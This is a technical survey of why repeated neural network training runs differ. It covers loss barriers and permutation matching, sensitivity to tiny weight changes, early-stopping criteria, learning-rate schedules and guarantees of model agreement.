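Suppose two trained networks have weights w₁ and w₂. Mixing them weight by weight, in proportions 1 − α and α, gives a new network. As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line from the first network to the second. The loss barrier is

barrier = max over α of [ L((1 − α)·w₁ + α·w₂) − (1 − α)·L(w₁) − α·L(w₂) ]

where L is the loss on a stated set of data. If the two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and their average has a loss of 1.5, the excess at the halfway point is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. Some papers subtract the plain average of the two losses at every point, which makes little difference when the losses are nearly equal. In practice, one computes the loss at a few points on the line. Kwok and colleagues use 11.

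Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is near zero, where a "mode" is a solution that training finds. Such networks behave as if they lay in the same basin, a bowl-shaped region of low loss, and averaging their weights does no harm. A straight path is a more demanding test than a curved one, because curved paths of low loss may connect most or all solutions. Finding a curved path therefore reveals little about a particular pair.

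The presence or absence of a barrier between two networks doesn't show whether they compute the same function. The two-unit network f and its swapped copy compute the same function, but their average has a high loss, so there is a barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still had different hidden representations, and they note that such networks can perform differently on individual examples.

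### Matching the units

If two networks differ mainly in the order of their units, putting the units in the same order should remove most of the barrier. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe three ways to do this. Activation matching compares what the units do:

1. Run both networks on the same training examples and record the output of every unit in one layer.
2. For each pair of units, one from each network, multiply their outputs example by example and add up the products. This gives a table of similarity scores.
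3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Fast, exact algorithms exist for this step.
4. Reorder the second network's units, with their weights and biases, to follow the pairing.
5. Do the same for every other hidden layer.

Weight matching needs no data. It searches for the order of the second network's units that brings its weights closest to the first network's, which is the same as maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights. For f and its swapped copy, the weights are (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3) and (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2), and the sum is 10. Swapping the copy's two units raises it to 16, so weight matching restores the original order.

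Weight matching is harder in deep networks because the order of units chosen for one layer affects the best order for the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption of computer science, no efficient algorithm can always find the best combination of orders. Their method finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

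The third method adjusts the order to directly lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the lowest barriers but needed much more computation.

None of these methods changes what the second network computes, so matching can show that two runs reached the same basin, but not that they learned the same function.

### Do separate runs differ mainly by relabelling?

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that the solutions gradient descent finds will probably have no loss barrier between them once reordering of the hidden units is allowed. Their experiments did not refute this.

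The conjecture is almost impossible to refute for networks of realistic width. ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible orders, so a search could fail even if a suitable order exists.

The best early evidence for the conjecture comes from *Git Re-Basin*. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, all three methods reached a zero barrier. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues achieved the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, but only with networks much wider than usual. At ordinary width a barrier remained, and on ImageNet matching reduced the barrier by 67%. They concluded that reordering is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it. They also constructed low-loss weights that no reordering can connect without a barrier. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee that solutions can be connected, so gradient descent must tend to find ones that can.

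Part of the remaining barrier arises because averaging distorts the values inside the network. *REPAIR* (2022) corrects these values after matching, which cut the barrier for ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76% to 20%.

Most of this evidence concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that a stronger claim remains open, namely that each network has a single order of its neurons that connects it to all the others at once. Even if every pair among networks A, B and C can be matched, the order of C that matches A need not match B. The paper's first evidence for the stronger claim is that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider.

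Reordering units is not enough to align transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. A common normalisation step divides this list by its overall size, which rotation leaves unchanged. The whole stream can therefore be rotated, and the surrounding weights adjusted to match, without changing the function. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used this freedom to align small six-layer models trained from different seeds. The table gives the barriers in test loss.

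| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned methods tune the alignment to lower the loss of mixtures of the two networks. Tuning with rotation removed the barrier between the vision models and about nine-tenths of the barrier between the language models. Theus and colleagues did not test models of the size companies now deploy.

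In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without matching their units, and their results make zero barriers harder to interpret. At 16 or 32 times the usual width, the averaged network's accuracy was only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points below that of the originals. Shuffling the units at random before averaging did little harm. The loss barrier also came close to zero once they corrected the averaged network's confidence with a temperature setting.

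Ito and colleagues explain this by following the values through the layers. At layer ℓ, the output of the averaged network is roughly

(1/2)^ℓ · (output of the first network + output of the second network)

The factor shrinks the final scores but doesn't change which answer ranks first. The averaged network therefore gives nearly the same answers as an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their scores. An ensemble can be accurate even when its members compute different functions, so at these widths a zero barrier is weak evidence that two runs differ only by relabelling.

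Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, make the units of a layer permanently non-interchangeable, for example by fixing some of each unit's weights at constant random values. If each unit then ends up with the same task in every run, one can average the networks' weights without first matching their units.

Blocking some of a unit's inputs stops it from being interchangeable with other units in some network designs but not in others. Suppose a unit can't receive the value of one pixel. If neighbouring pixels nearly always have similar values, the unit can use them instead and remain interchangeable with a unit that receives every pixel, at least on real pictures, though not on every possible input. Bürgin and colleagues show that interchangeability depends on how large a unit's weights must be to do a given job, because training tends to favour small weights.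 Their theory starts from the view that separate runs often learn much the same features and differ mainly in which unit learns which feature. It also allows for many networks that are only approximately equivalent, so that no relabelling of units makes them match exactly.

The results on wide networks and small transformers support the idea that separate runs often reach the same basin after relabelling. The runs must still differ by more than relabelling, because relabelling doesn't change a network's outputs, and repeated runs disagree in theirs.

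### One changed weight

Separate runs usually differ in many ways at once. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues removed every source of chance to isolate the effect of a small change to the weights. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. Both copies then finished training on the same batches, with the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the copies ended up identical, so any difference between them had to come from the changed weights.

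The experiments perturbed the weights in two ways. Batch perturbations push the weights along the gradient of one extra batch, as if training had taken a slightly different step. Gaussian perturbations add random noise in all directions. The sizes of both are given relative to the network's initial weights.

At the start of training, a batch perturbation of 0.01% created a large barrier between the finished networks. Applying a change of this size to a single weight still produced a barrier, although the change was well below the noise that hardware causes.

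This sensitivity fades quickly. When the team applied the same disturbances 0.5% of the way through training (step 125 of 25,000), the barriers were much smaller. The learning rate was still rising then, because its warm-up lasted for the first 2% of training. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial weights left any barrier.

A simple model shows how gradient descent can magnify a small difference. Suppose two copies differ by a small gap in one direction, and the loss has curvature h in that direction. One step with learning rate η changes the gap to

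new gap = (1 − ηh) · old gap

The gap shrinks if the loss curves upwards and the learning rate is small, because the factor is then between 0 and 1. If the loss curves downwards, the factor is greater than 1 and the gap grows. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a curvature of h = −1, the factor is 1.1, so 100 steps enlarge the gap almost 14,000-fold. The gap also grows if the curvature is positive but so large that each step overshoots by more than the gap before that step.

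This model predicts exponential growth as long as the factor stays above 1. Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in either the distance between the weights or the barrier over the course of training, and they leave the actual mechanism open.

A longer warm-up made training less sensitive, and so did a wider network with fewer layers. Even combined, these changes did not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at the start of training. The paper contradicts itself on two other settings. The main text says that larger batches increase stability and that weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, reduces it, but an appendix says the opposite about both.

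### Is the difference only a new order?

The disturbed copy might have ended in the same basin with its units rearranged. Kwok and colleagues tested this by applying the matching methods from *Git Re-Basin*, but the barriers did not fall.

They could not rule out that a better, more computationally intensive matching method would reduce the barriers. They consider this unlikely, because weight matching usually lowers the barriers between networks with different initial weights at least somewhat, and here it did not lower them at all. They also found that the copies' hidden representations differed more when the barrier was higher. Their measure, a variant of CKA, ignores the order of units, so differences in that order can't explain the pattern.

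Summers and Dinneen had earlier found stronger evidence in a similar experiment with a 14-layer network. They changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

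They then trained 100 networks that differed only by such a one-bit change. Pairs of these networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of test images. Reordering a network's units can't change its answers, so the one-bit change must have led to different functions.

### Fine-tuning is steadier, with exceptions

A pretrained network is usually far less sensitive to disturbances than one with random weights. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Disturbances of up to 1% of the initial weights left barriers of 0.00 between the finished networks, even when applied at the start of fine-tuning. The weights still moved apart, and a disturbance of just 0.001% left the two networks about 39 apart in straight-line distance.

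Fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 was slightly less stable than fine-tuning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Networks taken from early in pretraining were much less stable than fully pretrained ones.

For language models, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning more sensitive. When a BERT model was fine-tuned from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE. On QNLI it also produced the most accurate fine-tuned network, at 91% compared with 84% from the earliest checkpoint, so higher accuracy did not come with greater stability.

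OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters, was also more sensitive during fine-tuning on school mathematics problems after longer pretraining. A vision transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as one of the same size without it.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a network so closely to its original data that the network becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Their experiments also don't separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture, and each fine-tuning result is an average of only two repeats.

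### Which source of chance matters most?

Researchers have given different answers about what sends two runs to different solutions, partly because they compared different things. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, emphasised the initial weights. They found that networks trained from different random starts make more varied predictions than networks sampled from around a single solution. Their comparison doesn't show whether initial weights matter more than data order.

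*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that, for a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, sharing initial weights reduced disagreement between runs much more than sharing data order. With no source of randomness fixed, two runs on an ordinary processor disagreed on 7.96% of test images. Giving them the same initial weights lowered this to 5.74%. Giving them the same data order and augmentation, but different initial weights, lowered it only to 7.87%.

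*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that changing the initial weights and changing the data order caused similar amounts of variance in scores. Each generally caused less than half as much variance as drawing a new sample of the data.

Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time, with 100 runs for each:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Disagreement rate |
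|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |
| All the usual sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

If the first four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. The observed standard deviation is 0.26, hardly more than for any one source. In a small language model and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a one-bit change also caused about as much disagreement as all the sources together.

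Any one source of randomness can produce nearly all of the variation between runs, because training magnifies small differences. Each source changes the weights slightly, and the difference grows until the two runs are about as far apart as separate runs get. In this network, the size of the first change hardly matters, and a second source adds little once the runs have separated. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the variation comes from each source.

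This explains several of the conflicting results. Fixing the data order achieves little if the initial weights still differ, because that difference is enough to separate the runs. Initial weights and data order can cause equal variation, as in the 2021 benchmark study, because both act as triggers for divergence. Drawing a new sample of the data can have a larger effect because it also changes the loss that training minimises.

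A new random start may not be necessary for a good ensemble. Summers and Dinneen found that combining two networks raised accuracy by 1.82 percentage points, whether the networks started from different random weights or from weights that differed by only one bit.

But sensitivity to small changes doesn't explain all of the disagreement between runs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports that runs with the same initial weights agreed more than runs with different ones. GPU runs that differed only in the order of arithmetic disagreed on 3.7% of pictures, less than half the rate with every source of variation active. Summers and Dinneen saw something similar on MNIST, where a one-bit change led to disagreement on 0.30% of pictures and all sources together led to 0.56%. They suggest that the effect of a small change may depend on the architecture, the network's capacity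 and how closely it fits its training data.

Linear models, which have no hidden layers, are the clearest exception to this instability. After a one-bit change, Summers and Dinneen's linear models stayed close together throughout training and ended with identical predictions on the test set. Their loss never curves downwards, so small gaps between runs don't grow if the learning rate is suitable. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

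The two main studies also seem to conflict on when randomness matters during training. Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity falls sharply within the first 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, introduced randomness only after that, and still found nearly the full spread in accuracy.

The experiments differ in two ways that could explain this. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once, while Summers and Dinneen kept training random at every step for the remaining 450 epochs. Kwok and colleagues also measured barriers, while Summers and Dinneen measured the spread in accuracy, and networks in the same basin can still differ in accuracy and in their answers. Early training may therefore largely settle a run's basin, while later batches continue to affect its answers to individual questions.

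## How does the stopping rule affect the model that comes out?

The network that a run produces depends on when training ends, because later batches can still change the network's answers. It also depends on which checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) the team keeps. A run can end at epoch 400 while the team keeps the weights from epoch 205, because those did best on the validation set. A stopping rule therefore has to specify both when training ends and which checkpoint to keep.

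### Rules in use

Four kinds of condition are common:

| Rule | Training ends when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | the run reaches a set number of steps, epochs or tokens | someone must choose the number in advance |
| Training-loss threshold | the training loss falls below a set value | a run may never get there, or may get worse on new data first |
| Small gradient or small improvement | the gradient, or the recent fall in the loss, is close to zero | progress can stall and then resume |
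| Patience | the validation score has not improved for a set number of checks | noise in the score can end the run too soon |

Teams can also train for a fixed length, save checkpoints, and afterwards keep the one with the best validation score. This selection doesn't affect when training ends.

A patience rule does both. Let v(t) be the validation score after epoch t, with higher scores better. A patience of T ends the run at the first epoch t for which

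v(t − T) ≥ max of v(t − T + 1), …, v(t)

and the team keeps the best checkpoint up to that point. In this version, a tie doesn't count as an improvement. Other versions ignore small gains as well, so the checkpoint they keep may not have the highest score. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, required a gain of at least 0.5 percentage points when pretraining one network. The rule kept the checkpoint from epoch 299, although three later ones scored up to 0.34 points higher.

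### Prechelt's three criteria

Validation-based rules guard against overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. The simplest rule stops as soon as the validation error rises, but in practice the error often rises briefly and then falls again. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) shows a small network's validation error curve, which has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The error was lowest at epoch 205, but only 1.1% lower than at the first deep dip, at epoch 45.

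Prechelt compared three families of criteria. Write E_va(t) for the validation error after epoch t, E_tr(t) for the training error, and E_opt(t) for the lowest validation error so far. The *generalisation loss* is the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds that minimum:

GL(t) = 100 · ( E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1 )

The criterion GL_α ends training after the first epoch with GL(t) > α.

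The PQ criteria tolerate a larger rise while the training error is still falling quickly, since the network may yet recover. They measure progress over a strip of k epochs:

P_k(t) = 1000 · ( average E_tr over the strip / lowest E_tr in the strip − 1 )

PQ_α ends training at the end of the first strip for which GL(t) / P_k(t) > α.

The UP criteria ignore the size of a rise and count how often the error goes up:

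- UP₁ ends training at the end of the first strip with E_va(t) > E_va(t − k).
- UP_s ends training at t if UP_(s−1) would have ended it one strip earlier and E_va(t) > E_va(t − k) again.

So UP₃ needs three rises in a row, each measured over a strip of five epochs in Prechelt's experiments. None of the criteria is certain to end a run. For example, errors of 180, 185, 184, 189, 188 and 193 trend upward but never trigger UP₂, because they never rise twice in a row. Prechelt therefore also ended any run whose progress P_k fell below 0.1 or that reached 3,000 epochs. Every run returned the weights with the lowest validation error reached before it stopped.

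### When two validation items decide

Suppose a team uses GL₂, which ends training when the validation error is more than 2% above its minimum. The validation set has 1,000 items, and the lowest error count so far is 180.

If the next check gives 185 errors, GL is 100 · (185/180 − 1) = 2.8. Training ends, and the team keeps the network with 180 errors. If the next check gives 183 errors, GL is 1.7 and training goes on. Later the count falls to 170, and the team keeps that network. The two runs differ by only two errors at one check, but they end with networks from different stages of training. A difference of one error can be enough, because 184 errors would also have ended the run.

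Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. For a two-class task with an error rate of 18%, the variance formula that Jordan tested on repeated runs, e/(2n), gives a standard deviation of about nine errors on 1,000 examples. Even a change in the order of arithmetic can therefore alter how long a network trains.

Another criterion, PQ₀.₅, might have led to a different decision after the same rise. With 185 errors, if the average training error over the strip is 2.4% above its minimum, P_k is 24, the quotient is 0.12, and training continues. If the average is only 0.4% above the minimum, P_k is 4, the quotient is 0.69, and training ends.

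### What longer training bought

Prechelt tested 14 criteria on 1,296 runs. The runs covered 12 problems, with three data splits per problem, 12 network shapes per split and three runs per shape. Prechelt applied all the criteria to the same runs, so differences between criteria could not come from the seeds. The table gives averages for seven of the criteria, with time and error relative to GL₂. The last column gives the share of runs in which each criterion found the lowest validation error of any of the 14.

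| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | +2.4% | 59% |
| GL₁ | 0.82 | +1.0% | 68% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 0 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | −0.3% | 67% |
| GL₅ | 2.01 | −0.9% | 77% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | −1.2% | 80% |
| UP₈ | 3.26 | −1.2% | 76% |

The slowest criteria gave a test error about 4% lower than the fastest one did, but took about four times as much training. The 4% is relative, so an error rate of 20% would fall to a little over 19%. Switching from UP₂ to GL₂ gave most of the improvement and took 31% more time. The remaining 1.2% required training for about three times as long as with GL₂.

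Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, the longer account of these experiments, also reports that fast criteria made the training time more predictable, while slow ones made the quality of the network more predictable. A slow criterion is less likely to stop training at an early dip in validation error, but its stopping time varies greatly from case to case. The GL criteria did especially badly on one problem, which included the only data set split by date instead of at random.

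The measured spread comes from runs with different network shapes and data splits, so it only roughly indicates how much repeated runs of one procedure would vary. The networks also had at most 32 hidden units, and the largest data set had 7,200 examples, so we shouldn't expect the exact trade-off to hold for large modern networks.

### One criterion with two jobs

A criterion that picks good checkpoints may still be a poor guide to when to stop training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested this on 26 tabular data sets with small networks and on two image collections with ResNet-50. They trained every network for its full planned length and recorded the validation and test scores after each epoch. From these records they worked out which checkpoints post-hoc selection and a patience rule with T = 20 would each have kept from the same runs.

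They measured the cost of each choice as

gap = (best test score in the full run − test score of the kept checkpoint) / best test score in the full run

The best test score served only as a comparison, and it is hard to match because the highest of thousands of noisy scores is partly luck.

The validation criterion was either the score the researchers cared about or one of three losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. PolyLoss is a variant of cross-entropy, and C-Loss can be less sensitive to outliers and wrong labels. For networks trained with cross-entropy on the tabular data, the table shows the gap that the worst 5% of cases exceeded. Macro-F1 is a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

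| Target score and procedure | Cross-entropy | C-Loss | PolyLoss | Target score itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, post-hoc | 12.5% | 19.3% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| Accuracy, patience | 17.1% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1, post-hoc | 31.2% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 17.1% |
| Macro-F1, patience | 33.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% | 43.4% |

The target score was the best criterion for both measures when used to choose a model from the whole run, but the worst when also used to decide when to stop training. C-Loss went from worst to best for accuracy with the same change.

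A likely reason is that accuracy changes only when a prediction changes. The smallest data set had 1,000 examples, which left about 135 for validation, so accuracy moved in steps of 0.74 percentage points. Accuracy can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the cross-entropy is still falling, and the patience rule counts a tie as no improvement. Apicella and colleagues did not separate the effect of stopping too soon from the effect of choosing badly among the checkpoints already available.

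No selection criterion was best in every setting. The largest reversal was in image networks trained with C-Loss, where selecting by macro-F1 gave a worst-5% gap of 3.7% after full training but 97.2% with patience-based early stopping. Some of the early-stopped runs must have ended before the network had learned much.

The study used only one patience value, 20 epochs, which is very short compared with the 20,000 epochs that the tabular networks could run. A longer patience would probably shrink the difference, since the two procedures become identical when the patience equals the full length of the run. The study also included no transformers. Still, the results are a good reason to use separate criteria for ending a run and for choosing a checkpoint, or at least to test a criterion on the task it will be used for.

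### What "trained to convergence" can mean

Researchers often describe a network as "trained to convergence", which can mean that the weights have stopped moving, that the gradient is close to zero, that the loss has stopped falling, or just that the run has reached its planned end. A network can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so the phrase alone doesn't specify the stopping point.

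The weights may keep changing however long training runs. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that the weights were still making large movements through flat regions after the loss seemed to have converged. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, start from the finding that weights often oscillate indefinitely. They study the long-run behaviour of training instead of a final set of weights, and prove that the stability of this behaviour is related to how well a network does on new data.

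A small gradient is also an unreliable sign of when to stop. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the gradient over the full training set. It shrank as expected for CIFAR-10 and BERT when the optimiser was good, but it hardly fell for GPT-2 and grew for ImageNet, even though both of those networks were still improving.

In a language model with 120 million parameters, the gradient more than doubled in size towards the end of training. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, traces this to weight decay acting together with normalisation layers and a falling learning rate. For a normalised layer under plain gradient descent, the sizes of the gradient and the weights tend towards the ratio

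‖gradient‖ / ‖weights‖ = √(2λ/η)

where λ is the strength of weight decay and η the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter doubles the ratio. A rule that waited for a small gradient would therefore be least likely to end the run just when the schedule was bringing it to a close.

Two networks with equal loss can compute different functions, because the loss is an average over examples. If one network has losses of 0.1 and 0.3 on two examples and another has 0.3 and 0.1, both average 0.2. Even networks with zero training loss can compute different functions, as the earlier example of f and g showed.

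The same is true of validation loss in language models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that models with the same pretraining loss and the same architecture could still differ in how well they did on later tasks, especially when the loss was close to the lowest achievable value. Runs stopped at the same loss can therefore still give different answers.

### Token budgets and learning-rate decay

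A loss curve can also look flat only because the learning rate is too high for further progress. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a bound for convex losses and a constant learning rate:

expected excess loss after t steps ≤ (1 − ημ)^t · ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²

Here w₀ is the starting point, w* the minimum, μ a measure of curvature, and σ² a bound on the noise from small batches. With a learning rate η = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, a thousand steps shrink the starting-point term more than 20,000-fold. The noise term, ησ², stays the same however long training continues, and only a lower learning rate reduces it. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the bound is a guide but isn't guaranteed to hold.

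Developers of language models lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which largely fixes the stopping point in advance. The common cosine schedule lowers the rate along a curve that reaches its minimum at a planned final step, so a team that stops halfway does so while the rate is still high. Bergsma and colleagues describe it as well established that stopping partway through a longer schedule gives a worse result than completing a schedule planned for the shorter run.

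The learning rate schedule can matter more than the amount of training. In one set of experiments, a model with 610 million parameters reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with the learning rate falling to zero than after 200 tokens per parameter with the rate falling to a tenth of its peak.

Developers set the token budget based on cost. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least computation, but many developers train small models for much longer because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 286 tokens per parameter. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, had a budget of 50 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. A model can still be learning when it reaches its budget. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), benchmark scores kept improving throughout the last 400 billion tokens of training.

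Many recent models use a schedule called warmup–stable–decay, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls at the end. This lets a team start training before choosing the run's length. For the models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), whenever the team needed a finished checkpoint, it copied the current state and lowered the learning rate to zero on the copy, while the main run continued at the constant rate.

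*Training for the Model You Return* (2026) points out two limits to this flexibility. Before the decay starts, the loss curve understates how good the model could be, and once it starts, the rest of the run is tied to a single training budget. The paper instead keeps the learning rate constant and returns an average of the weights from many steps. In its tests on a small GPT-2 model, no decayed copy ended with a lower loss than the averaged weights. Earlier work had usually found averaging less effective than decay, according to Bergsma and colleagues, so it is still unclear whether averaging can match decay in large models.

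Training to a fixed budget may still leave a choice of checkpoint. When training text is scarce and the model passes over it many times, overfitting becomes a risk again. The experiments in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore start the learning-rate decay from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, then report the lowest validation loss during the decay. The best state to stop in can also depend on later training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that leaving out the decay makes a model better after fine-tuning.

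Choosing the late checkpoint with the best benchmark score mostly selects a lucky one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge spanned a range of 1.7 points across the final 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, reporting the best one instead of the average adds nearly a point.

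They also trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. A team that trains only one model can therefore use its last checkpoints to estimate roughly which benchmarks are noisy. Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces the noise. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because models kept switching between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the rarer one.

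### When a shared rule brings runs closer

Two runs with the same stopping rule can train for different lengths of time. Ponnock trained vision transformers to copy the attention patterns of a pretrained network, and stopped each run once validation accuracy had gone 25 epochs without improving by at least 0.1 points. Three runs that differed only in their seeds stopped at very different epochs. Ponnock then repeated each run without the rule, up to the planned 300 epochs. The repeats matched the original runs at every check they had in common, so any difference in the final networks came from the extra training.

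| Seed | Stopped at epoch | Accuracy when stopped | Accuracy after full schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| 1 | 220 | 86.1% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 290 | 88.0% | 88.3% |

The stopping rule widened the spread between runs from 0.6 points to 5.6. The runs had been learning at almost the same pace, and near epoch 145 seeds 0 and 1 had about the same score, with seed 1 at 82.9%. But the score fluctuated by about 0.44 points from check to check, and in seed 0 the fluctuations happened to hide the progress for 25 epochs. Seed 0's learning rate was still 59% of its peak when training stopped, so it had the most to gain from continuing.

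The early stops also changed the study's conclusion. Ponnock compared these networks with fine-tuned ones on robustness, the ratio of accuracy on unfamiliar pictures to accuracy on familiar ones. With the stopping rule, the fine-tuned networks led by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points, all above the one-point threshold Ponnock had set in advance. After full training schedules, the leads were 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points. Robustness took longer to develop than accuracy, so a rule based only on accuracy tended to stop training before robustness had fully developed.

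Very different stopping times can also be harmless. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) describes four runs whose best epochs were 24, 35, 56 and 80. Their validation scores differed by only 0.0015, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the curve had levelled off.

The slope of the curve explains both results. If two runs follow about the same curve and stop d epochs apart, then

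difference in score ≈ slope of the curve · d

In Ponnock's runs, accuracy rose by about 0.04 points per epoch between the earliest stop and the latest, so a run that stops 75 epochs earlier than another would score about three points lower. On a plateau, accuracy barely changes from one epoch to the next, so the stopping time hardly affects the score.

A shared stopping rule brings the runs' scores closer together when it takes every run to a plateau, or to the end of the same schedule with a learning rate near zero. Very short training leaves real differences in quality between runs, as in Jordan's four-epoch networks. The rule adds variation when the stopping time depends on noise and the network is still improving, which is more likely with a small validation set.

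Training every run for the same number of steps can leave them with different abilities, because some learn more slowly than others. The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, for example, learned to continue a repeated sequence at different points in training, so stopping them all at one step could stop some before they had learned this and others after. A rule that waits for each run to plateau can reduce this difference if its patience is long enough that noise doesn't end the run early.

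Neither kind of rule makes runs agree on individual answers. The Pythia runs all trained for the same number of steps, but the resulting models often gave different answers to the same question.

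## What makes repeated runs agree more closely?

With a strictly convex loss, every run that reaches the minimum on the same data ends with the same weights, whatever the seed. Neural networks have no such guarantee for their weights, but they have weaker guarantees for their predictions. Several changes to training also make runs agree more often in practice, though they usually have drawbacks.

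### What averaging reveals about disagreement

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, build their guarantees on a short identity. Suppose two networks predict a number, such as a price. On one item their errors are r₁ and r₂, each the prediction minus the right answer. For any two numbers,

(r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − 4·((r₁ + r₂)/2)²

The left side is the squared difference between the two predictions, because the right answer cancels out. On the right, (r₁ + r₂)/2 is the error one would make by averaging the predictions. Taking the mean over all data gives

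D = 2 · (MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2·MSE_avg)

where D is the mean squared difference between the networks, MSE₁ and MSE₂ are their mean squared errors, and MSE_avg is that of the averaged prediction. For example, if the right answer is 10 and the networks predict 8 and 14, the squared errors are 4 and 16, and the average prediction, 11, has a squared error of 1. The formula gives 2 · (4 + 16 − 2) = 36, which is the square of the gap of 6.

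If both networks have an error of 0.10 and the average of their predictions has an error of 0.095, D is 2 · (0.20 − 0.19) = 0.02, so their predictions typically differ by about √0.02 ≈ 0.14. If averaging doesn't lower the error, D is zero. Anything that limits how much averaging can lower the error therefore also limits how much the networks can disagree, even if both are inaccurate.

### When near-optimal networks must agree

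Two networks can be combined into a larger one that feeds the same input to both and outputs the average of their results. If each has at most n hidden units, the combined network has at most 2n, so its error can't be lower than the lowest error possible with 2n hidden units.

Let R(n) be the lowest mean squared error, over all data of the same kind, that ReLU networks with at most n hidden units can approach, however one connects the units. Eaton and colleagues prove that if two such networks each have an error of at most R(n) + ε, then

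D ≤ 4 · (R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

For example, if R(n) is 0.100, R(2n) is 0.098 and ε is 0.001, then D is at most 0.012. Near-optimal networks must agree closely if doubling their size would barely lower the error, although their weights, and even their wiring, can still be completely different.

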